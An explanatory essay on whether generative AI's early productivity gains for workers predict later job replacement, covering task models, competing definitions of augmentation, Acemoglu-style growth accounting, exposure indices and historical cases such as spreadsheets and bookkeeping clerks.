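# Do a Technology's Early Gains for Workers Predict Whether It Will Later Replace Them?

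## What early gains are and what they might predict

A new technology can help workers do their jobs, or it can do some of the work in their place. Many technologies have done both, sometimes years apart and sometimes at once. Economists usually measure the help as a rise in output per worker, and in the past few years they have measured it many times for generative AI, software that writes text or computer code on request. They disagree about what such a rise implies for the same workers later.

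Suppose that 100 customer-support agents start using an AI assistant that drafts replies, and each closes 15% more cases an hour. If the number of cases stays the same, the company now needs about 87 agents (100/1.15). If cheaper service brings in 15% more cases, it still needs all 100. Now suppose that some years later the software closes 80% of the original caseload without an agent. With the assistant's help, about 17 agents can handle the other 20% (20/1.15). For the original caseload, the drafting assistant reduces the number of agents needed by 13, and the later automation reduces it by another 70.

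These figures are assumptions, and the last one overstates how much work the software saves, since the cases it cannot close are probably the slow ones. If those take twice as long as the average case, the desk needs about 35 agents. The 80% cannot be calculated from the 15%, because the 15% describes what an agent achieves with the software and the 80% describes what the software achieves alone. So we can't tell from the 15% when the software will be able to close cases without an agent, or whether it ever will.

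A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call the task a notional concept because it can be defined broadly or narrowly. Augmentation means a person still does the task but uses the technology to produce more or better work. Automation means the technology does the task alone, without a person checking it.

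How one divides work into tasks therefore affects whether a use of AI counts as automation or augmentation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a data scientist's single request for a report involves both. The AI system fetches the data and runs the analysis, and nobody looks at either, so both steps count as automated. The scientist does check the report, so the drafting counts as augmented.

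An early gain is the rise in output per worker that researchers observe while people still do the job with the new tool. Displacement is a fall in the demand for workers because machines have taken over their tasks. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on training for AI-era jobs, defines it as the net fall, after counting any extra demand that higher productivity creates. The paper distinguishes displacement from exposure, which is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, whether by helping workers or replacing them. All 100 agents at the support desk are exposed from the first day, but whether any are displaced depends on what happens later.

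### Three meanings of "augmentation"

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from the word augmentation, which different literatures use for different things.

In studies of how people use AI, "augmentation" describes a way of working. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Anthropic, 2025) sorted conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into five patterns. It counted a conversation as automation if the user handed over a task and took the result, or kept pasting error messages back until the code ran (a "feedback loop"). It counted a conversation as augmentation if the user worked on a draft with the model, asked it to explain something or had it check finished work. Of the conversations, 57% were augmentation and 43% were automation.

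That split depends on how feedback loops are classified. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), which draws on 3,364 task-level patterns from Anthropic's data, counts them as augmentation and puts the augmentation share at 78.7%. Feedback loops account for 32.5 percentage points of that, so classifying them as Anthropic does would lower the share to about 46%. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which rates tasks country by country, defines augmentation differently. It recognizes augmentation only where the technology reduces the human labor in a nontrivial part of the task and excludes "generic productivity boosts", so augmentation saves labor by definition.

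These labels don't measure what happens to the demand for workers. An agent who goes back and forth with the assistant over every reply is a clear example of augmentation, but her team may still shrink from 100 people to 87.

In growth theory the word has a mathematical meaning. Labor-augmenting technical change is anything that multiplies effective labor: if output is F(K, C·L), where K is capital and L the number of workers, then a rise in C has the same effect on output as hiring more people. Nobody needs to be holding a tool. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work through a model in which machines do a fraction β of all tasks and people do the rest. There the multiplier on labor is

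C = (1 − β)^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ describes how well one task can stand in for another. When tasks are complements, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, ρ is negative. The exponent is then negative as well, and C rises as machines take over more tasks. With ρ = −1, going from half of all tasks automated to three quarters raises C from 4 to 16. The intuition is that the same workforce concentrates on fewer tasks and so gets more of each one done. (Capital meanwhile spreads more thinly, and if tasks are good substitutes the whole result reverses.) So in this model automation itself is labor-augmenting, which is close to the opposite of what a reader of the usage studies would expect.

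In *New Frontiers*, a study of new kinds of work, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared the text of US patents with two descriptions of each occupation, one of what its workers produce and one of the tasks they perform. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled the output, because a better or more varied product may call for new expertise, and as automation if it resembled the tasks. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails augments the occupation that includes nail technicians, and a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing automates the work of mail handlers. The two kinds of patent tend to affect the same occupations, so it is hard to infer from a helpful invention that an occupation is safe.

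Some researchers have begun to drop the word "augmentative". *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US payroll records, originally followed Anthropic in using it. The August 2026 revision switched to "complementary" because augmenting technical change already had a distinct formal meaning in growth theory. A technology complements workers if more of it raises demand for them, and substitutes for them if more of it lowers that demand. The new word is better because it refers to the effect on demand, which is what we want to know. But the study still uses Anthropic's classification, which is based on how people converse with a model, and those conversations don't show how many workers an employer will want.

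Even with careful definitions, "one person's automation can be another's augmentation" (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023, *The Turing Transformation*). Software that finds the right refund rule automates part of what an experienced support agent knows, and it greatly helps a new recruit.

### The task model

Economists who study automation commonly use the task model, which *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) sets out at length. To make and sell a smartphone, for example, a firm must design it, produce the chips and camera, assemble the parts, manage the stock and market the phone. In the model, the firm assigns each task to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. A worker's cost per unit is the hourly wage divided by hourly output, and a machine's is its price divided by its productivity. Machines have zero productivity in tasks they cannot yet do.

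Automation, in this model, is a jump in the machine's productivity from zero to a level at which it undercuts the worker. Two things follow. The workers lose those tasks, which is the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper, so output grows and with it the demand for all the tasks that people still do, which is the productivity effect. In the simplest version, where groups of workers do not compete for one another's tasks, small changes obey

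change in a group's wage = (1/λ) × (growth of output − share of the group's tasks lost),

where λ measures how readily production can shift from one task to another. If automation takes 5% of a group's tasks and lifts output by 1%, the group's wage falls. If it takes 1% and lifts output by 5%, the wage rises. The number of workers is fixed here, so the whole adjustment falls on pay. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, lets people work less when pay drops, and then a loss of tasks can reduce employment too.

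New tasks raise the wages of the group that gets them and increase labor's share of national income, whereas automation always lowers that share. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, because new tasks bring labor back into production. For example, advances in radiography made radiology a major occupation, and new design software created work for people who could use it.

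Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo compared 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. They found that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wage rose 8.5% and its hours rose 26%. These are comparisons between groups, so they leave out any productivity gain that all groups shared.

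The support assistant in its first phase doesn't fit neatly into any of these three effects. It makes agents faster at their existing tasks, as a better drill does for a carpenter, without removing tasks or adding new ones. In the model, this is labor-augmenting technology, and its effect on the workers who use it is uncertain. When agents close more cases per hour, the value of closing each case falls. If tasks are complements, this price effect outweighs the gain in quantity, and most of the benefit goes to other workers. The same economists therefore argue against using "augmenting technology" as a label for everything that works alongside people, since a tool that speeds up existing tasks can lower wages, while new tasks raise them.

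In the model, a worker's productivity in a task and a machine's productivity in the same task are separate quantities, and no equation links them. An early gain is a rise in the worker's productivity, while automation requires a rise in the machine's. At a given wage, the early gain even makes automation slightly less attractive, because an agent who closes 15% more cases an hour costs 13% less per case, and the machine has to beat that lower cost. Anyone who claims that early gains predict replacement, or that they predict its absence, has to add to the model an account of how the technology develops or how firms respond to it.

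### What there is to predict

Asking whether an early gain predicts replacement combines separate questions about the direction, size and timing of the later effect and about which workers it affects. A forecast can be right about one of these and badly wrong about the others.

Direction is whether employers will later want more of these workers or fewer. Output per worker is a poor guide to that, because it rises in either case. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson sort technologies into five types, with examples mostly from an electrician's work:

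| Type of technology | Example | Output per hour | Value of human expertise | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Rises | Up or down | About unchanged |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Rises | Up or down | About unchanged |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics | Rises | Rises | Rises |
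| Expertise-leveling (lets less expert workers do others' tasks) | Blood oximeter | Rises | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down |

Output per hour is the same in every row of the table, so a researcher who measures only output per hour cannot tell the rows apart. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar result in a model of the whole economy, where more AI raises output per worker whether AI complements labor or substitutes for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that making workers more productive can increase or reduce the number of jobs, depending partly on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices.

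Studying the firms that adopt a technology does not settle the question either. These firms often add staff relative to their competitors, but Restrepo points out that theory predicts this anyway and that it doesn't show how total employment changes. He also warns against using sales per worker, a common measure. If a firm's sales per worker rise relative to those of a competitor that pays the same wages, the firm has come to rely more on capital or skill, but may not have become more productive.

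A small productivity gain from automation can come with a large displacement of workers. In the task model, the gain from automating a group's work equals the share of tasks the group loses multiplied by the saving on each task. If machines do the tasks only 5% more cheaply than people, a 1% saving on the group's work means it has lost 20% of its tasks. If machines do them 50% more cheaply, the same saving means it has lost only 2%. Economists call the first case "so-so" automation, in which machines are just good enough to displace people but not good enough to make anyone much richer.

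Demirer and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which a firm fits AI into existing jobs at existing wages, from a long run, in which it redesigns those jobs and wages adjust. Early gains belong to the short run. In their model, improvements in AI may for some time barely change how a firm divides the work, until AI crosses a threshold and the best division changes abruptly. A steady series of small gains would then be a poor guide to when a large change will come.

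It also matters which workers gain. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a technology's distributional effects depend more on whose tasks it automates than on whether it automates tasks at all. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson report that between 2000 and 2018 the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60%, while their average earnings fell relative to the rest of the economy. Ride-hailing apps likely explain both trends. They made knowledge of the streets unnecessary, which opened the trade to almost anyone with a car and a phone but removed the advantage of drivers who had spent years learning the city.

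Ride-hailing also shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as a later stage of a technology. Driverless taxis from companies such as Waymo and Zoox may now take over the driving, but they are a separate invention from the app. How well the app matched passengers with drivers was unrelated to whether a car could steer itself. Similarly, Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time. Decades later, in a long strike in 2023, they resisted AI, which threatened the skill they sold. An early gain could in principle help predict what the same technology will do once it improves, but it is much harder to see how it could help predict the effects of a different invention that has yet to arrive.

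With AI, the two cases are hard to distinguish, because the same model can draft replies for a human agent this year and, after an upgrade, send them without her. People also change how they use a model even when it stays the same. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that the share of conversations in which users simply handed Claude a task rose from 27% to 39% within eight months. The rise could be due to better models or to users learning to delegate. Anthropic noted that these explanations could have very different implications for the labor market.

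There are four main views on how early gains relate to what follows. The first is that the more of a worker's time a tool saves today, the more of the job a machine will later do alone. The second is that tools that make workers more productive keep raising demand for them, because cheaper output sells in larger quantities and new products create new tasks. The third is that machines help workers as long as some part of the job still needs a person and replace them once no part does, so a real gain can come just before a loss. The fourth is that firms and developers choose which kind of technology to build and how to use it, so no measurement of early gains could settle the outcome in advance. Brynjolfsson (2022) takes this fourth view in his warning about a "Turing Trap" of machines that automate people's work instead of augmenting it, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson share it.

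## The view that early gains measure later replacement

At the support desk, a 15% gain let about 87 agents do the work of 100. People who extrapolate from early gains start from this arithmetic, add up the time saved across all tasks and jobs, and treat the total as the amount of labor employers will later do without.

Three arguments support treating early gains as a measure of later replacement. First, researchers measure the savings, often in randomized experiments, while most competing forecasts depend on someone's judgment of what machines will eventually be able to do. Second, the view connects what a worker achieves with a tool to what a machine achieves alone, which the task model does not. If software saves a minute of drafting, it can presumably already do a minute's worth of drafting. Third, because tools tend to improve, a total computed from today's savings looks like a minimum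 for later replacement.

### Acemoglu's formula

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns productivity, not jobs. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI would add within ten years to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labor and capital that go into it. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. A household that spends 5% of its budget on heating, and sees the price of heating fall by 10%, gains about 0.5% of its budget. The theorem applies the same reasoning to a whole economy:

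TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) rework the calculation and explain that each of its two terms is itself a product. Acemoglu starts with the tasks that AI could speed up, which account for 19.9% of GDP. He assumes that using AI will be cost-effective in 23% of them, a figure from a study by Svanberg and colleagues that compared the costs and benefits of computer-vision systems for US firms. Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6% of GDP for the affected tasks.

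For the saving on labor he takes 27%, the average of a 14% gain among customer-support agents and a 40% gain in an experiment with professional writing. Labor accounts for only 57% of value added in the affected work, so the total cost of those tasks falls by about 15%. Altogether,

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007,

which is a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's formula estimates only productivity gains. Someone extrapolating to job losses could subtract 27% of the labor in 4.6% of tasks, which is about 1.2% of all labor, or one worker in 80. This assumes that the affected tasks account for the same share of labor as of GDP, and that total output does not rise.

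### Larger results from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula, changed three of the four inputs and got a result almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, central case | Their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving on labor | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
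| Labor's share of value added | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities an occupation requires instead of its tasks. Aghion and Bunel think it is probably close to a share of GDP, though it isn't strictly one. They raised the 23% because it reflects costs at the time of the computer-vision study. If computing gets 22% cheaper every year, AI will be cost-effective in about half of exposed tasks within ten years, and if it gets 50% cheaper, in about 80%. Their higher saving includes a 56% gain from an experiment with programmers, which Acemoglu had excluded because the task was too narrow. It also uses the 25% gain that support agents reached after a few months with the tool instead of their initial 14%.

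The exposed share contributes a factor of 3 to the roughly tenfold difference, the share of tasks where using AI is profitable contributes 2.2, and the saving contributes only 1.5. The productivity experiments provide estimates of only the saving, so measuring early gains could not settle most of the disagreement.

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applied the same theorem to time savings estimated from Anthropic's own usage data. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would take a professional alone and how long it took with AI. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, which saved about 80% of that time. Anthropic weighted each task by its share of working time in an occupation and by the occupation's share of US wages, and assumed no time savings for tasks missing from the sample. This gave 1.8 percentage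 points of extra labor productivity growth a year for ten years, which corresponds to about 1.1 points of TFP growth a year, some fifteen times Acemoglu's figure.

The total here depends mostly on the saving per task. Taking 80% off the time makes a task five times as fast, and Anthropic uses the logarithm of that speedup, 1.6, where Acemoglu uses 0.27. The affected tasks would then need to make up only about 11% of wages to produce the total. But the 80% is Claude's own estimate, made without data on the time people spent checking or repairing the work after the conversation ended. Anthropic notes that randomized trials had mostly found smaller savings (56%, 40%, 26% and 14%), and that at least one had found a loss of time.

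A few months later, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, corrected the estimate for tasks that Claude fails at by multiplying each task's time saving by its success rate, again as judged by Claude. The estimate fell from 1.8 points to 1.2 for conversations in the chat product and to 1.0 for requests that businesses' own software sends to the model through the API.

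According to a footnote in the same report, the estimate is much more sensitive to which rare tasks are counted. Many such tasks appear when the sample grows from 100,000 conversations to a million. The report excludes tasks with fewer than 200 observations, a cutoff chosen because it reproduces the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Including every task with at least 15 observations raises the estimate to about 5 points a year.

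Haskel and Corrado call the method "task accounting" and cite a review in which forecasts, most made this way, range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year. Because that range is so wide, the formula is more useful for finding where forecasters disagree than for making a forecast.

### Exposure indices

The 19.9% at the start of Acemoglu's calculation goes back to an exposure index, which adds up tasks in much the same way. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, introduced the most influential such index, which counts a task as exposed if a large language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. According to Anthropic's March 2026 study of labor-market effects, a task scores 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if the model needs extra software and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, which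 Anthropic weights by working time.

For example, an agent might spend half her time writing replies (score 1), 30% looking up accounts (0.5, because the model needs a link to the company's records) and 20% calming angry callers (0). Her job then scores 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. If every exposed task ran exactly twice as fast, she would save 40% of her time but still be involved in every part of the job, so the score does not mean that software could do 65% of it.

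*GPTs are GPTs* found that about 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas and a co-author point out that the paper was clear that exposure means AI can be involved in a job. Many readers took exposure to mean the share of the job that would vanish.

Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, object that such measures record whether a task is technically feasible and ignore the economic, legal and social conditions that determine whether and how fast people adopt the technology. For instance, authorizing drug refills counts as fully exposed, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it.

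Anthropic's index, "observed exposure", is meant to narrow this gap. A task counts only if a language model could do it and people already use Claude for it at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical index is 94% and the observed index is 33%. The observed index is more realistic, but it is still a weighted sum over tasks.

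### Four premises

Forecasting replacement from any of these sums requires assuming that the effects on separate tasks can be added together, that the saving on each task stays as measured, that the set of affected tasks stays fixed, and that saved time leads to fewer workers.

Adding up the gains on individual tasks works well while those gains are small. Suppose a job's output needs every task in fixed proportions, and one task takes a fifth of the worker's time. If AI cuts the time for that task by 15%, output per hour rises by 3.1%, and Anthropic's sum of logarithms gives 3.3%. If AI cuts it by 80%, output per hour rises by 19%, but the sum gives 38%. Even if the task took no time, output per hour would rise by only 25%, because the rest of the job would take as long as before.

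Appel and colleagues tested how much their own estimate depends on how tasks fit together. Without the correction for failed tasks, the estimate of 1.8 points falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 if tasks are fairly strong complements, and rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 if workers can shift toward the tasks that AI speeds up most. Fast improvement therefore makes the premise less reliable, because it produces large gains, and for large gains the answer depends on how tasks fit together.

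The sum also assumes that speeding up one task doesn't affect the others, which Imas and a co-author think is wrong for most real jobs. Anthropic's own data implied large time savings on separate software tasks, but it cites a randomized trial in which developers building complete features saved no time with AI. In models where a job's output depends on every task going well, simple addition doesn't work at all.

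The saving per task does not stay at its measured level either, and it can rise or fall. Over 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, so savings on messier work may be smaller. But the support agents' gain nearly doubled within months of their getting the tool, as they and their employer got used to it. Acemoglu's 27% comes from two studies published in 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. Anthropic calculated its 1.8 points by assuming that AI would stay as capable for ten years as it was in late 2025, which the company called unlikely when it published the figure.

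More importantly, the saving can jump when a machine takes over a task completely. Suppose the tasks in Acemoglu's calculation needed no labor, and the software cost next to nothing. The 27% saving would rise to 100%, and the ten-year gain would rise from 0.7% to 2.6%. If cheaper computing also made AI worthwhile in 80% of exposed tasks, the gain would be 9%, and the share of all labor no longer needed would rise from 1.2% to 16%. The formula is only a rough guide for savings this large. As at the support desk, we can't tell how close that jump is from the gain measured with an assistant.

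Jones and Tonetti, who studied automation in the US economy since 1950, point out that when machines improve gradually, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself produces no productivity gain. The gain comes afterward, because machines keep improving faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the study's data. If wages and machine prices stayed the same, a 3-point difference would make the machine about 26% cheaper than the worker after ten years. But the workers lose the task at the start, when the measured saving is zero.

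The premise that the set of affected tasks stays fixed is the weakest of the four. Anthropic first found that 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. By January 2026, when Appel and colleagues pooled all the reports so far, the figure was 49%. Pooling can only raise the figure, but an increase of more than a third is still hard to reconcile with a fixed set of tasks. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Close to six in ten expected a larger share within a year, and over a third expected it to cover most or nearly all of their tasks. The respondents are frequent users of one product, so they may be too optimistic, but they also see more of what the technology does than most people.

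The list can also omit whole areas of work. A task that no tool helps with today adds nothing to the sum, even if machines can soon do it. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper sets aside the most important channels, including faster research. Aghion and Bunel likewise say their estimate leaves out the automation of producing ideas, so it may be too low.

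The formula does not include the step from saved time to fewer workers. At the support desk, that step held only if cheaper service did not bring in enough extra cases to fill the saved time. It also depends on whether small savings can be combined. Five agents who each save a fifth of their time can be reduced to four, but a school can't cut a teacher who saves a tenth of her time by planning lessons faster, because her class still needs someone in the room. Faster technical progress doesn't settle whether employment falls, because larger savings free more labor but also allow larger price cuts, which can increase demand.

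A forecast of job losses based on today's savings and today's list of tasks will be too low if AI keeps improving. It will be too high if tasks depend on one another or if employers use the saved time to produce more. These errors need not cancel out. Early gains therefore don't set a minimum for later replacement either. At best they set a minimum for what the technology can do, and employment could still stay the same or rise.

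### Which jobs come first

The weaker claim that early gains may show which jobs AI will affect first, though not by how much, holds up better against these objections. AI helps most with tasks it already does fairly well, and firms have also gone furthest in connecting it to their work in those jobs. Anthropic's March 2026 study rests on this assumption in comparing the most exposed quarter of workers with those who have no exposure. Computer programmers rank first on its index, with 75% coverage, followed by customer service representatives.

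Usage data provide some evidence for this order. Coding was an early success for AI assistants, and Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding tasks were continuing to move from assisted use in chat to more automated workflows in the API. The overall trend is less consistent. The share of chat conversations in which users hand over a task rose to 39% by August 2025 but fell back to 32% by November, possibly because new product features encouraged people to work alongside the model.

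Official job projections weakly support this view. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034. For programmers, whose exposure is 75%, that amounts to 4.5 points. The theoretical index of Eloundou and colleagues shows no such relationship, which suggests that actual use is more informative. But this compares exposure with a forecast rather than actual employment, and Anthropic itself notes that past government projections have added little to simply extending existing trends. It also cites an earlier study that ranked jobs by how easily firms could move them abroad. The study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but ten years later most of them had kept growing at a healthy rate.

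Early gains may even rank jobs in the wrong order of risk when the jobs differ in how many tasks they contain. Imas and a co-author compare management consultants, who have many exposed tasks, with long-haul truck drivers, who have few. A firm that automates a consultant's slides still needs the consultant, while a firm that automates driving can save the driver's entire wage and so has reason to spend far more on automation. Companies such as Aurora Innovation already run driverless trucks on limited routes. An index of early gains from language models would rank the consultant well above the driver, but Imas and the co-author think the driver's job is in more danger.

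## The view that tools keep raising the demand for workers

On this view, a consultant becomes more valuable to her firm when software makes her slides, because she can spend the saved time on work that software can't do. An early gain is then a sign that the technology complements workers, and employers should come to want more of them.

Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, makes the best-known case that tools keep raising the demand for workers. Firms have bought labor-saving machines for two centuries, and the share of American workers in agriculture fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, so he asks why most people still have jobs. His answer is that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it". Most work needs several inputs, such as calculation and judgment, and more of one rarely removes the need for the other. If a machine makes calculation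 cheap and reliable, an hour of judgment achieves more, and an employer has reason to pay more for it. He illustrates the idea with the O-ring model, in which one faulty step ruins the whole product.

Higher productivity also makes people richer, and they spend the money. An average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but most people prefer to work longer and buy more. Some of that spending creates jobs in other industries. Cars reduced demand for blacksmiths and stable hands, but motorists' spending created jobs in motels and fast food restaurants.

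Autor cites US bank tellers, whose numbers rose modestly while cash machines spread, but warns against treating them as typical. He argues that whether automation helps the workers it affects depends on three conditions. First, workers have to be able to do the tasks that remain. A builder who is good with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will generally earn less. Second, those tasks have to be hard for many other people to take up, or newcomers will hold wages down. When US house prices rose, so many people became real estate brokers that the average broker earned no more than before. Third, buyers have to want more of the product. Americans spend a growing share of their income on health care as medicine improves, but the share they spend on food fell even as farming improved greatly.

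A 15% gain in output per worker at the support desk doesn't show whether the agents can handle harder cases, how many other people could handle them, or how many extra cases cheaper service would bring in.

The argument also depends on some tasks being left for people. In 2015 Autor expected these to be mostly tasks that people can do without being able to state the rules, such as writing a persuasive paragraph. He discussed machine learning as a way to automate such tasks but found the tools of the time inconsistent, whereas language models can now write persuasive paragraphs. His principle could still hold for whatever tasks remain, but it doesn't predict how many will.

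### Work that did not exist in 1940

Technology can also raise the demand for workers by creating new tasks. Autor and colleagues measured new work with an index that US census staff use to classify the job titles people write on their forms. Staff can add a title if it keeps appearing and fits none of the roughly 35,000 entries. The index gained "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. By this measure, about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in kinds of work added to the index since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

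The 60% figure is a rough estimate. The Census Bureau doesn't count the workers in each title, so the researchers assumed that if half of an occupation's titles are new, half of its workers hold them. They could check this for 1940, because the individual census records from that year are now public. Employment in new titles rose with their share of all titles, but less than one for one, so the true figure may be lower than 60%. A new title also doesn't always mean a new activity, since restaurants had sommeliers before 2010, but too few for the title to have its own entry.

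To find out whether technology produced the new work, Autor and colleagues turned the text of every US patent since 1920 into a numerical summary of its meaning and compared it with descriptions of each occupation. A mat​ch with an occupation's job titles, which stand for its output, counted as augmentation, and a match with its task descriptions counted as automation. They kept the closest 15% of matches in each decade, and one patent could count as both. For example, a patent on storing confidential information augments computer scientists and automates the work of billing clerks.

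Occupations with 10% more augmenting patents gained new titles about 1.8% faster over a decade. Automating patents made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the augmenting ones. Occupations also gained fewer new titles if they faced more competition from Chinese imports, and more if their customers belonged to growing age groups.

The two kinds of patent had opposite effects on employment. Inventors may favor occupations that are growing anyway, so the researchers isolated the patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. Over the whole period, 10% more augmenting patents raised an occupation's employment by about 0.36% per decade, and 10% more automating patents lowered it by 0.42%. Before 1980, the estimates were +0.52% for augmenting patents and −0.28% for automating patents, though the true effect of the automating patents could easily be zero. After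 1980, they were +0.28% and −0.51%.

The same occupations tend to receive both kinds of patent, so their combined effect matters. An occupation with 10% more of each would have gained about 0.2% in employment per decade before 1980 and lost about 0.2% per decade afterward. The researchers warn that patent counts are too crude for firm conclusions about such a change. The estimates also compare occupations within an industry, so they don't show what happened to total employment. But they give little support to the idea that tools raise demand for workers at a steady rate.

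Between 1940 and 1980, much new work appeared in middle-paid office and factory jobs. Since then it has appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, for people without degrees, in low-paid services. Stenographers, typists and bookkeepers were among the fast-growing occupations of the earlier period, and bookkeepers had received somewhat more augmenting patents than automating ones. A forecaster in 1980 who relied on that record would have expected bookkeeping to keep growing.

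### Spreadsheets

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale for the Apple II in 1979. Until then a spreadsheet was usually a large sheet of ruled paper that clerks and accountants filled in by pencil, using a calculator. If the hourly wage changed in a company's annual budget with a column for each month, someone had to recalculate the wage bill, total cost and profit for each month and for the year, 39 figures in all, and a mistake in one could spoil several others. In VisiCalc the user entered the formulas once, and the program recalculated everything that depended on the wage. Lotus 1-2-3, released for the IBM PC in 1983, added charts and simple database functions. Microsoft's Excel followed in 1985 and eventually took over the market.

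The early gain was large, and it went both to clerks who kept the books and to analysts who used them for planning. The number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks in the United States later fell, from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, according to census data in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025). The share of US employment in clerical and administrative work as a whole fell by about one percentage point per decade, while the share in professional jobs rose by 1.7 points and the share in management by 1.1.

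These growing professional and managerial groups include teachers and engineers as well as accountants and financial analysts, so spreadsheets can explain only a small part of the growth. They also can't explain the whole decline in clerks, because payroll and accounting programs took over bookkeeping tasks too. The numbers fit the usual story that spreadsheets hurt clerks and helped analysts, but they reflect the effects of computers in general.

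Autor explains how computers helped professionals while replacing many of the support staff they employed. Computers let professionals spend less time gathering and processing information and more time interpreting it. Demand for their work grew even faster than their output, which he thinks is probably true of medicine, law and finance. New workers also entered these fields slowly, because many professions require years of study.

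The early gains from spreadsheets were therefore consistent with both outcomes. Recalculating a budget in seconds saved a clerk and an analyst the same amount of time. Calculation was much of what employers paid the clerk to do, but for the analyst it was the work needed to answer a question, and a manager who used to order one version of a budget might now want twenty. Predicting in 1980 what would happen next would have required knowing what else each of them did and whether anyone wanted more of it, as well as how much time they saved.

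### Which tasks the tool removes

Autor and Thompson generalize this account. They assume that workers must do all the tasks in their job that machines don't, so the most demanding of those tasks determines who is qualified. If software takes over the easier tasks, the remaining job is harder, fewer people qualify and wages rise. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and wages fall. Routine tasks, meaning those whose rules a programmer can write down, can be the easy part of one job and the expert part of another.

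Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose work involved many routine tasks. The table combines figures from the study with details from a shorter essay by Autor and Thompson in *Beyond Job Displacement*.

| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Filing, basic arithmetic | Tracking stock, calculating prices |
| Tasks that remained | Complex reconciliation, solving problems | Counting and stocking goods |
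| US employment, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Real hourly wage, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

Multiplying employment by wages shows that employers' total spending on bookkeepers fell by only about 5% in real terms (0.685 × 1.39 ≈ 0.95), if hours per worker stayed the same. That spending was spread over almost a third fewer people, so whether computers complemented bookkeepers or substituted for them depends on whether we measure pay or jobs.

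To test the account more widely, Autor and Thompson compared the official task descriptions of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by vocabulary, assuming that expert tasks require words that are rare in ordinary English and specific to a field, such as plumbing or engineering. An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with 18% higher wages, and an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation with about 5% lower employment.

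Among occupations with the same change in expertise, those with 10% more tasks had about 14% more employment and 3% higher wages. So removing easy tasks raises wages by increasing the expertise a job requires, but it also lowers both wages and employment by leaving less to do.

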